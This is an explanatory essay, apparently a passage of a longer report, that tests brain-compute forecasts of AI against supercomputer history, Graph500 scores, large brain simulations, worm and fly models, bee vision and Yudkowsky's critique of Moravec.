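The largest AI clusters are missing from the TOP500. Andrew Rohl, who directs Australia's National Computational Infrastructure, says companies such as xAI and Google keep many of their most powerful AI systems off the list because of sensitivity or cost (*Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking*, Liu 2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). If each chip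 performs 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s and needs two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that much power would support roughly 10^21 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thinks the brain's work is unlikely to require more.

### Precision and sustained speed

The figures for chips and supercomputers measure arithmetic at different precisions. The TOP500 uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits, because small rounding errors can build up and spoil physics simulations. Neural networks can use 16-bit numbers, which carry three or four digits, and often shorter ones. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced, reaches 1.67 × 10^19 FLOP/s on a mixed-precision version of the TOP500 test, which IT-Online reports is 9.2 times its standard score.

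The brain estimates don't require 16-digit precision, so the table may date the crossings too late. The error is small for the early machines because they had no special circuits for very short numbers, and halving the length of a number typically doubled their speed at best. Hardware was improving fast enough in those years that a doubling in speed moves a crossing by about a year.

Peak speed can also mislead, because it is the rate a machine would reach if every arithmetic circuit were busy at every tick of the clock. ASCI White had a peak of 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s but sustained only 7.2 × 10^12, according to TOP500's *November 2002* (2002). Going by peak speed would therefore date the first crossing to ASCI White instead of the Earth Simulator. LineShine sustains a larger share of its peak, about 80 per cent on Linpack (TOP500, 2026).

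Linpack produces unusually high speeds, though, because it performs many operations on each number it fetches from memory. A second test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), solves equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. The processors do only a few operations on each number and spend most of their time waiting for the next one. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranks LineShine first on this test too, but at 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 1 per cent of its Linpack score. Japan's Fugaku was the first machine to reach 10^16 FLOP/s on HPCG, in 2020, nine years after the K computer had passed that speed on Linpack.

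It is unclear whether Linpack or HPCG is the better guide. The brain's wiring is sparse, with each neuron connected to a few thousand of the 10^11 others, so a program that copied the wiring would probably run closer to the HPCG speed. Most of the large networks now used in AI instead multiply dense tables of numbers, as Linpack does. The date at which hardware "matched the brain" can therefore move by most of a decade depending on whether the program is sparse or dense, which the brain estimates don't specify.

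### Memory

The early machines were also short of memory. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses takes 100 to 1,000 terabytes. The Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes, enough for at most a tenth of the synapses. Roadrunner had 98 terabytes, roughly enough for the lower count but with no room to record which neurons each synapse connects. Fugaku has about 4,900 terabytes, according to Graph500's machine list, and could store four bytes for each of 10^15 synapses.

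Cheap hardware falls much further short on memory. The RTX 2080 Ti matches Moravec's figure for the whole brain in arithmetic, but its 11 gigabytes of memory are about one nine-thousandth of the lower requirement. A program that does the brain's work by a different method might not need a byte for every synapse, just as it might not need an operation for every spike. Anyone who treats the card as a brain-rate computer has to assume that a program can do this work with that much less memory.

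### Traversed edges per second

A large computer also spends much of its time moving results between processors, which FLOP/s do not measure. Graph500, a ranking separate from the TOP500, measures this in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The computer builds a very large random network of points joined by links, called edges. It then starts from one point and follows the edges outward until it has visited every point it can reach. Its score is the number of edges it follows each second.

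AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies the same measure to the brain by treating neurons as points, synapses as edges, and each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversal:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

This estimate is appealing because it avoids the hardest question in estimating the brain's operation rate, which is how many operations a spike is worth. Spikes carry most long-distance signals in the brain, and neuroscientists can count them.

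In November 2014 the leading computer, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, scored 2.4 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the bottom of the brain's estimated range. Fugaku held the record in June 2025 with 2.04 × 10^14 TEPS, according to RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025). In November 2025 Nvidia doubled that to 4.1 × 10^14 with 8,192 H100 chips in a commercial data centre in Dallas. By this measure, the leading machine entered the brain's range about a decade ago and was still below the top of it in late 2025.

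Arithmetic speed does not predict this score well. Frontier, the first machine to exceed 10^18 FLOP/s, does arithmetic more than sixty times as fast as Sequoia, but an earlier Graph500 table lists it at 3.0 × 10^13 TEPS, only a quarter more than Sequoia. Programming effort explains some of these differences. Nvidia's engineers wrote new software for their run that let the chips exchange messages without going through ordinary processors, and Frontier might score higher if someone put similar work into its software.

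The comparison with the brain has weak points, most of which AI Impacts acknowledges. It assumes that following an edge conveys as much as a spike does, and it ignores all communication inside neurons. The test networks also differ from the brain in shape, with about 32 links per point, compared with several thousand per neuron. AI Impacts expects differences in shape to matter little, because the time a search takes depends mainly on the number of edges. The network in Nvidia's run had 35 trillion edges, and the brain has five to nine times as many synapses.

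AI Impacts also estimated what a brain's worth of communication would cost. Using 2014 figures, it put the price at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour and guessed that it would fall below $100 within seven to fourteen years, or between 2021 and 2028. If an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, Nvidia's run cost some $16,000 an hour, and the same price per TEPS puts the brain's range at about $700 to $26,000. On these figures, the price fell less than tenfold in eleven years, whereas AI Impacts had expected a tenfold fall every four years. A record-breaking cluster may not be the cheapest source of TEPS, so the true fall may be larger, but communication seems to have become cheaper much more slowly than arithmetic.

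### What the first brain-rate machines did

The Earth Simulator ran models of the global climate and the solid earth. Roadrunner, which IBM built for the Los Alamos National Laboratory, was used mainly for nuclear weapons research, with some time for work on the human genome and the weather, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Supercomputer Roadrunner Takes Petaflops Hurdle* (2008). In 1998, Moravec had expected supercomputers to be used for this kind of work.

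Roadrunner would have been hard for AI researchers to use even if Los Alamos had offered it to them. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009* describes it as a hybrid of ordinary AMD chips and an advanced version of the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3. Programmers had to divide each calculation between the two kinds of chip. Rewriting code for such a machine is practical for a laboratory with a fixed set of weapons codes, but not for a researcher who changes the program every week.

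AI research meanwhile ran on far smaller equipment. Its best-known result of the period is AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained at the University of Toronto in 2012 to sort photographs into a thousand categories. It won that year's ImageNet contest by a wide margin and persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks. They trained it on two graphics cards for video games, which took five to six days and about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. On Roadrunner the same amount of arithmetic would have taken:

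5 × 10^17 FLOP ÷ 1.03 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 490 seconds, or about eight minutes

This assumes AlexNet would have run as efficiently as Linpack. If it had run at only a hundredth of Linpack's speed, as HPCG does on modern machines, the training would still have finished within 14 hours. Even the Earth Simulator, ten years before anyone trained AlexNet, could have done the arithmetic in about four hours at its Linpack speed.

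So a shortage of fast computers cannot explain why AlexNet's result came in 2012 and not in 2002 or 2008. Researchers had known how to train networks of this general type since the late 1980s. In 2002 they lacked a large enough set of labelled photographs, since ImageNet appeared only in 2009, and several of the techniques that made AlexNet work were newer still. Cheap hardware also helped. A student with two graphics cards could spend months training a network, changing the design and training it again without asking anyone's permission, whereas no committee would have granted time on a weapons computer to a method that most of the field distrusted. This agrees with what Moravec told Hanson about the need for many attempts, though the two cards had a combined peak of only about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, well below Moravec's figure for the brain.

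### Was brain-rate hardware ever tried on AI?

A few AI projects used hardware near the lower brain estimates before the large training runs of recent years, not counting simulations meant to copy brain tissue rather than produce a useful program. Watson, IBM's system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, ran on a cluster with a peak of about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. In 2012, researchers at Google trained a network for three days on ten million images from YouTube videos, and it developed units that responded to human faces and to cats. They used 16,000 processor cores with a combined peak of a few times 10^14 FLOP/s. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used 176 graphics chips and 1,202 ordinary processors when it first beat a professional player in 2015, with a combined peak somewhere near 10^15 FLOP/s.

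None of these was an attempt to build a general mind. Watson and AlphaGo ran programs specialised for a single game. Google's network was closer to a test because it had to learn from raw, unlabelled images, but it trained for only three days, while the brain keeps up its operation rate for years. No AI project of the period seems to have had a 10^15 FLOP/s machine to itself for even one year. Los Alamos ran Roadrunner for nearly five years before shutting it down in 2013. At its Linpack speed, Roadrunner could have performed about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, enough to train AlexNet some 300,000 times.

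## What do brain simulations and small animal brains show about hardware without the right program?

Neuroscientists, unlike AI researchers, got time on supercomputers that matched the lower estimates of the brain's operation rate. They used large computers to simulate networks of neurons as big as an animal's cortex, and eventually as big as a human brain. These simulations are the closest we have to a direct test of brain-sized hardware without the brain's program. Worms and insects allow another test, because computers fast enough to match their nervous systems have been cheap for decades.

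### Networks the size of a brain

A network the size of the human brain can be simulated without a supercomputer, but slowly. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich, whose simplified neuron is one of the models whose compute Carlsmith estimated, simulated a network of 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 ordinary processors. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate. The cluster had far too little memory to store the connections, so the program regenerated them at every time-step. This works only if the connections never change, so the network could not learn.

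IBM's researchers stored every connection, so memory limited the simulation. Modha (2007) reported simulating 8 million neurons, nearly as many as a mouse has in its cortex, with 6,300 synapses each, on a BlueGene/L with 4,096 processors. The network fitted into one terabyte of memory, about 20 bytes per synapse. Its connections followed a synthetic pattern, and it ran ten times slower than real time with each neuron firing about once a second.

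Two years later the same group simulated a network larger than a cat's cortex. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes a network of 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses, run on Dawn, a machine at Lawrence Livermore with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The runs used every node and all the memory, according to Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*. The network ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time and had no task.

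A few days after IBM presented the work, the neuroscientist Henry Markram called it a hoax in an open letter, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009). He complained that IBM had reduced each neuron to a single point, with none of a real cell's branches or ion channels. Markram's rival project, Blue Brain, did model those details. In 2015 it published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, which also performed no task.

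In 2012 IBM passed 10^14 synapses in a simulation on the Sequoia supercomputer. The network had 530 billion neurons, more than five times as many as a human brain, and ran 1,542 times slower than real time. But it had only about 260 synapses per neuron, compared with several thousand in the brain, and each synapse was a single bit that recorded whether a connection existed. IBM was testing the design of a planned chip, and said the network was not a realistic simulation of a human brain. In 2013 a Japanese and German team used 82,944 processors of the K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons, and one second of activity took 40 minutes. The team was mainly testing software, so it connected the neurons at random.

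In 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. They took the connections between brain regions from one person's scans, then tuned the network until it reproduced the slow blood-flow signals recorded from that person at rest and during a visual task. Reproducing signals recorded while someone does a task is much easier than doing the task. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes human-scale runs so far as feasibility tests. In late 2025, researchers at Jülich in Germany announced plans to use JUPITER, Europe's first computer to reach 10^18 FLOP/s, to simulate a spiking network with about as many neurons (20 billion) and synapses (100 trillion) as the human cortex.

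Other groups have chosen detail over size. A Japanese and American team used Fugaku to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, divided into 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*, 2025). The model treats each neuron as a tree of interacting compartments, and simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds (Liarokapis, *Simulation of How Brain Works*, 2025). If the run occupied all of Fugaku, the machine could have performed about 10^19 FLOP for each simulated second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain with much simpler neurons takes only about 10^14 FLOP/s. A single current GPU can calculate that fast, but it has 288 gigabytes of memory and the simulation needs one to two terabytes.

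| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Computer | Times slower than real time | Source of the connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | almost 10^15 | 27 processors | 4 million | statistics, regenerated at every step |
| IBM, 2007 | 8 million | 5 × 10^10 | BlueGene/L | 10 | synthetic pattern |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 9 × 10^12 | Dawn | 100 to 1,000 | measured statistics of cortex |
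| IBM, 2012 | 5.3 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^14 | Sequoia | 1,542 | map of a macaque's brain regions |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10^13 | K computer | 2,400 | random |
| Fudan, 2024 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^13 | 14,012 GPUs | about 100 | scans of one person, and statistics |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | almost 10 million | 2.6 × 10^10 | Fugaku | 32 | statistics from mouse data |

### Why none of these networks was intelligent

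The last column of the table contains most of the explanation. A modeller can learn from statistics that cells of one type contact about a tenth of the nearby cells of another type, but not which cells those are or how strong each contact is. An animal's skills and memories depend on exactly those details, so a network wired from averages has the brain's size and general pattern of connections but none of those skills or memories.

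A much smaller network from the same period supports this explanation. In 2012 Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo published Spaun, which has 2.5 million spiking neurons, about 1/640 as many as IBM's cat-scale network. Spaun takes images of digits as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm. Its eight tasks include repeating a list from memory and completing a number pattern. Eliasmith's group decided what each population of neurons should compute, then solved for the connection strengths that would compute it. So simple simulated neurons can perform useful tasks once someone has chosen their connections for those tasks.

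Markram's explanation, that the neurons were too crude, is less convincing. Spaun also uses point neurons, and the units in networks that recognise photographs are simpler still. The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku has the detailed neurons he wanted, but its designers present it as a tool for studying epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease, not as something that behaves like a mouse. The model also leaves out plasticity, the changes in synapses that let an animal learn.

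IBM's cat-scale network had synapses that could change, but it had no teaching signal or body, and it ran for very little time. At the K computer's pace, simulating an hour of experience would take 100 days, and simulating a month of an animal's learning would take two centuries. In the largest runs, then, learning was missing partly because the computers performed too few operations, so these runs can't be used to separate the effects of missing learning from those of missing operations.

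### A worm with 302 neurons

Computing speed stopped being an obstacle to simulating the roundworm *C. elegans* decades ago. The worm has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues allow at most 4 million FLOP/s per neuron in their figures for mice. At that rate, the worm would need about 10^9 FLOP/s, which the fastest supercomputer could already deliver in 1986.

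Forty years later, nobody has simulated everything a worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, connects a model of the nervous system to a simulated body that crawls. Signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm cannot react to what it touches. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added that feedback. It models 136 of the neurons in detail and a body with 96 muscles. The researchers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings, assigned parameters to the rest by grouping them with similar cells, and used a computer search to find synapse strengths that made the whole network's activity realistic. The simulated worm zigzags up a chemical gradient towards food much as a real one does, but it does little else. Real worms also search for mates, sleep, seek out a preferred temperature and learn which smells mean food.

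The wiring diagram shows which neurons touch, but not how strong each contact is or, in many cases, whether the contact excites or inhibits. Researchers have recorded electrical activity in only a few of the worm's cells. When Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often took routes one would not expect from the anatomy. Many travelled by neuropeptides, chemicals that drift between cells without passing through a synapse. The worm makes more than 300 of these, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them.

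Researchers have also tried to predict the worm's brain activity from recordings alone, without modeling its biology. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on data from 284 worms and could predict brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Based on how the errors shrank with more data, they estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Data is again the constraint, because the networks are small and take little compute to train.

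Sceptics of brain emulation often cite the worm, and the online guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) gives their complaint as "Still no convincing digital worm." The lack of one may overstate how hard brain emulation is in general, because most of the worm's neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, unlike a mammal's, and the worm relies heavily on neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so part of the delay may come from how little work has been done.

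The fruit fly is a more encouraging case, even though its brain has about 140,000 neurons. After volunteers and researchers finished a wiring map of the adult brain, Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation with more than 127,000 very simple neurons. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses in the map, and its sign from the chemical that the neuron probably releases. They adjusted only one other number, which scaled all the synapses together. The model got 91 per cent of 164 predictions right, mostly about which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. Random wiring could not have given this result at any speed, so in this case what had been missing was the map.

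But Shiu's model has no body, its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and it does not learn. Lappalainen and colleagues used the map to set the connections in a network of 45,000 neurons from the fly's visual system, which greatly narrowed what was left to learn. They then trained the unknown connection strengths on film clips until the network could judge the direction of movement. After training, some of its neurons responded to movement as experimenters had measured in real flies.

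Maps of this kind do not exist for mammals. The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre and contains about 120,000 neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping the whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Software has since reduced the cost of correction. Even so, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts emulation of a human brain a few decades away.

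### Honeybees and image classifiers

The runtime estimates are for programs that match a brain's abilities without copying its neurons, so a more direct way to check them is to compare how much computation an animal and an ordinary program use on the same task. Eleni Shor made this comparison for one task in 2021, as part of a project at Open Philanthropy. Shor was testing Cotra's claim that image-recognition programs were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation.

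For the bees, she used a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture and then flew to one of four others, which showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. The matching picture led to sugar water. Each bee made about 80 rewarded visits in which the right choice was identical to the sample. The researchers then tested the bees with new pictures that matched the sample only in kind. The bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, although they had not been trained to sort pictures by kind.

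Shor compared them with a 2019 program that sorts pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into five kinds after seeing one example of each. It is right 72.8 per cent of the time. She estimated that the bees would score about 55 per cent with five choices. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, and by applying Carlsmith's method Shor got roughly 10^10 FLOP/s for the whole brain. She assigned a third of it to the task and guessed that a bee takes five seconds to choose:

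Bee: 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10^10 FLOP per choice

Program: 2 × 10^7 FLOP per picture

The program therefore did slightly better with a thousandth of the computation. Shor put little weight on the factor of a thousand, because Carlsmith's figures could be 100 times too high or too low. The comparison also favours the program because it only sorts pictures, while a bee uses the same eyes and neurons to judge distance, land on flowers and find its way home. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the study, guessed that a fair allowance for this would reduce the factor from 1,000 to about 20. The comparison also leaves out the computation used to train the program on many thousands of labelled pictures.

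Shor took the result as mild support for using biological anchors, since the two figures could have been much further apart. That is reasonable for a single skill, because the result shows that a computer trained to do one thing a bee does can do it with no more computation than the bee uses. Showing that equal computation gives equal ability would require a program that does everything a bee does on 10^10 FLOP/s. Nobody has written one, even though any recent phone is faster than that.

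### Moravec's lizard, mouse and monkey

Moravec made a forecast about animals that can be checked in the same way. In *Robot*, he described four generations of general-purpose robots, ten years apart, each with the computing power of an animal's brain.

| Due | Animal | Operations per second | What Moravec expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | several times 10^9 | robots that do many different chores by fixed programs | robot vacuum cleaners and warehouse carts, each built for one job |
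| 2020 | Mouse | 10^11 | robots that learn on the job from reward and punishment | robots that learned to walk in laboratories, few products that learned |
| 2030 | Monkey | several times 10^12 | robots that rehearse their actions in a model of the world | not yet due |
| 2040 | Human | 10^14 | robots that reason | not yet due, though programs without bodies already reason in words |

Robot hardware reached Moravec's estimates of animal and human brainpower early. In 2004 he wrote that the vehicles of his company, Seegrid, carried computers that performed about 10^9 operations per second, which he equated with the brainpower of a guppy. By 2018 Nvidia sold a module for robots that performed about 3 × 10^13 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, more than his estimate for a monkey. Its 2022 successor exceeded his estimate for a human, though only at low precision and with a shortcut that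 skips zeros.

Robots have developed later than Moravec predicted. No robot on sale in 2010 had a lizard's range of abilities, and none in 2020 could cope in an unfamiliar house as a mouse does. Moravec also expected robots to gain animal abilities in roughly the order they evolved, with reasoning last. Instead, programs learned to write essays and solve hard mathematical problems while robots still had trouble clearing a table. If computing power set the order, skills that take an animal little brain should have come first. Programs had an enormous supply of human writing to learn from, but there was nothing comparable for moving a hand.

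### The spider's agility

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character of Moravec argues that evolution is stupid, so engineers with as much computation as evolution needed should find it fairly easy to arrange it into a mind. Yudkowsky replies that, if so, the supercomputers of the day should already do better at matching "the agility and vision of spiders".

Estimates of the computing power of a spider's brain support him. The brain has on the order of 100,000 neurons. Moravec's 1988 estimate works out to 100 operations per second per neuron, or 10^7 for the spider, and the method Shor used for bees gives about 10^9. The Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer launched in 1988, had a peak of nearly 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s, more than either estimate, but no program at the time could guide a body across rough ground as a spider does.

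Part of a spider's agility comes from its body, though. A small animal is strong for its weight and can fall without harm, and no engineer in 1988 could have built legs like a spider's for a computer to control. Simulating the body removes the need to build one. Vaxenburg and colleagues built a virtual fruit fly with 102 joint movements and trained an artificial network to control it. By 2025 the model could walk, fly and make sharp turns along the paths of real flies. The network did not copy the fly's wiring.

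Robot control has made the same kind of progress. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a controller for a four-legged robot on thousands of simulated copies at once. It learned to cross uneven ground in 20 minutes on one GPU, then worked on the real robot. The trained network is so small that running it takes only about 3 × 10^7 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the Cray's peak speed. If the GPU performed 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s throughout, training used at most about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, which would have taken the Cray seven months.

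So a computer of 1988 could have run a good walking program and, given enough time, could even have trained one. Researchers lacked a learning method that worked and a fast simulator for the program to practise in. Yudkowsky is right that having enough computation did not produce the skill. But his example does not show that computation is unimportant, because few researchers could have developed such a method if every attempt had taken seven months on a supercomputer.

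Rudin's group also didn't need a map of any animal's nervous system. Modellers of the worm need one because they want to reproduce a particular animal. Someone who wants only the ability can use computation in place of that knowledge, by letting training find the connections. Training the network to walk took about a billion times as many operations as running it for one second. The brain's operation rate doesn't indicate what that ratio would be for human abilities.

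## Does the absence of human-level AI refute the runtime estimates?

The Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, a rate that Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does. Eighteen years later, by most accounts, there is still no human-level AI. How strongly this counts against the runtime estimates depends on which of three claims we take them to support. The sufficiency claim is that human-level AI appears soon after some computer matches the brain's operation rate. The necessity claim is that it cannot appear before then. The opportunity claim is that researchers will probably build it once such a computer exists, though they may need many years.

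### What the years since 2008 count against

The delay is strong evidence against the sufficiency claim. Few forecasters made it outright, but Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, came near it in 1998, in the same peer commentary as Hanson. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's 256 chess evaluators, so a desktop computer with less than $6,000 of extra hardware would equal Deep Blue at any task. He thought human-level AI would then be "merely" a small matter of programming, but it still did not exist 28 years later.

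Carlsmith's figure assumes that the right program already exists. To refute it, someone would have to write that program and find that 10^15 FLOP/s is too slow to run it. Nobody had such a program in 2008, so the absence of human-level AI since then is almost no evidence about whether his number is right.

The necessity claim rules out only human-level AI arriving before computers match the brain's operation rate, so years without AI can't count against it. Moravec relied on the claim in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, where he blamed the poor results of computer vision on machines that were at least 100,000 times too slow. The evidence against it comes from single skills. In 2018 Paul Christiano remarked that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms,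 checked this roughly in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He points out that a network that plays superhuman chess can have fewer than 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. The gap is smaller in operations, because such a network applies most of its parameters at every square of the board. Judging one position therefore takes several billion FLOP, and a bee's 10^10 FLOP/s would be enough for only a few positions a second. But 10^10 FLOP/s is still 10,000 times lower than Moravec's figure for a human brain.

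Yudkowsky thinks the necessity claim is false for general intelligence too. He is confident that someone who knew enough could build a mind as capable as a human's with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain can take only about a hundred steps in sequence on a task like recognising a face. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast serial processor can imitate many slow parallel ones, but many slow parallel processors can't generally imitate a fast serial one, so some tasks that take the brain a great many operations should take a chip far fewer. Moravec made a similar point in 1998, when he wrote that the brain, unlike robots, is stuck with "shallow masses of very slow components".

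Yudkowsky's other argument is weaker. He notes that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum, and infers that evolution is unlikely to have made the brain's software efficient either. But the waste he describes comes from pumping ions in and out of cells. It increases the energy each spike uses and does not show that the brain uses more spikes than it needs.

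### Hardware, knowledge and the unknown requirement

The opportunity claim is the closest to what Moravec and Kurzweil believed, and Yudkowsky directs his main argument at it. He says the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of that knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. Knowledge grows, but nobody has a good measure of it, and the hardware requirement is almost entirely unknown. On this view, AI arrives when the available computing power, which is rising, reaches the amount required, which falls as knowledge grows.

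This example uses invented numbers to show how much the unknown requirement matters. Suppose the best available machine performs 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and becomes ten times as fast every five years. The table gives the year it meets the requirement.

| Machine needed with the knowledge of 2008 | Need falls tenfold every 5 years | Need falls tenfold every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s | about 2020 | 2028 |
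| 10^25 FLOP/s | 2033 | 2048 |

This calculation does not use the brain's operation rate. That rate measures how much computation a program designed by evolution needs, while the table depends on how much human engineers' programs need, given what the engineers know at the time. Yudkowsky compares Moravec to someone who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see better there. Moravec could estimate the retina's operations and extrapolate the speed of computers, but to predict a date he also needed the two quantities he could not estimate.

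Yudkowsky concludes that ignorance of any one of the three factors invalidates the whole prediction. This is too strong, because ignorance comes in degrees. Someone confident that the truth lay within the table would have a vague but useful forecast of 2020 to 2048. The forecast is worthless only if the requirement is uncertain by so many orders of magnitude that the crossing could fall in almost any decade. Yudkowsky believes the uncertainty is that large, and the range of the brain estimates alone gives him some support.

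In Yudkowsky's dialogue, his opponents also object that his argument would have misled him in 1988. They say that if engineers can beat biology, then Moravec's figure was too high, and Yudkowsky should have expected AI before 2010. He gives this objection some weight and admits that as a teenager he reasoned in much this way and hoped for AI by 2005. He answers that the figure may well be more than an expert builder would need, but that this does not help predict when AI will arrive, because nobody knows when builders will become expert enough.

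A looser form of the opportunity claim has also fared badly. Another character in the dialogue proposes that Moravec's number can set limits even if it cannot give a date, so that AI is unlikely while the best supercomputers perform 10^7 operations per second and likely to exist once they perform 10^19. If Colossus 2 runs at about 10^21 FLOP/s, as estimated from its power supply, it is already a hundred times past the upper limit. Anyone who accepted that limit and sees no human-level AI now has to raise it.

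### Matching the brain's energy use

Yudkowsky's second argument is that comparing operations was never a valid method. Nobody would infer from the brain's 20 watts that human-level AI should also need 20 watts, or that it would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. He asks why anyone should trust a comparison of operations when a comparison of power gives such an absurd forecast. People see at once that brains and chips use energy in very different ways, and he says they would see the same about operations if they knew how brains and future AI systems used them.

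But operations are a better guide than energy to what a machine can do. A program needs about the same number of operations on any machine, while its energy use depends mostly on the machine. El Capitan uses less than a hundredth as much energy per operation as Roadrunner did, so moving a program from Roadrunner to El Capitan would cut its energy use by more than 99 per cent and leave its operation count about the same. Energy also never held AI back. The first electronic computers drew thousands of times more power than a brain, and AI researchers in the 1970s had enough power but could not run enough operations.

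Yudkowsky's comparison works better when two different programs do the same job, because the operation count can then change enormously too. For example, Shor's image classifier outperformed bees with about a thousandth of the computation. Moravec had to assume that the brain's operation count was a fair guide to the count for a program nobody had written, and he had only a few examples from vision and chess to support this.

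The evidence since then suggests a loose connection. Shah's allowance for a bee's other abilities cut Shor's factor to about 20. Byrnes made a similar comparison for language, assuming that a tenth of the cortex handles language and concepts, that the whole cortex performs 10^14 FLOP/s, and that one thought takes 0.3 seconds. That makes 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process one piece of text and learn from it. The two figures differ by only a factor of ten, though the comparison treats one such step as roughly equal to one thought. If the brain's operation count were as irrelevant as its wattage, such comparisons should be off by far more, unless people have published only the close ones. The comparisons give some reason to use the brain as a guide to the size of the machine, but they don't show when anyone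 will write the program.

### Three explanations for the delay

Defenders of the runtime estimates can say that the figure for the brain's operation rate was too low, that cheap hardware came later than the first supercomputers to reach that figure, or that the software takes time to develop.

Anders Sandberg argued in 1998 that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too low. One of his reasons contained a slip. He scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, which gives a smaller total than Moravec's scaling by volume, but he concluded that the total should be larger. His other calculation does support him. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of 100 neurons, joined by 10^14 links, and let each link carry 100 spikes a second:

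10^14 links × 100 spikes per second = 10^16 operations per second

Lennie later inferred a low firing rate from the brain's energy supply. At that rate, the 100 neurons of a column would together send only about 16 spikes a second, and the total would fall to 1.6 × 10^15, still 16 times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting spikes is a poor way to measure computation because only the end result matters.

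This explanation was reasonable for about a decade, but faster hardware has made it hard to defend. The fastest supercomputers went from 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s in only six years, so a brain estimate that was a hundred times too low would explain only six years of delay. For the explanation to be enough on its own now, the brain's figure would have to be higher than the roughly 10^21 FLOP/s of the largest AI clusters. Carlsmith gives that less than a 10 per cent chance. Hardly any of the estimates he collected for programs that only have to do the brain's work are that high, except those based on the Beniaguev group's detailed model of a single neuron. The explanation is more plausible if communication between processors is the real limit, since by that measure the best machines were still within the brain's estimated range in late 2025.

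The explanation from price has the advantage that Moravec gave it in advance. The difficulty is deciding what counts as affordable. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, thinks his price of $1,000 is far too low. Grace (2015) calculates that a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour is worth about $1 million, which holds if it works day and night:

$50 × 24 hours × 365 days × 3 years ≈ $1.3 million

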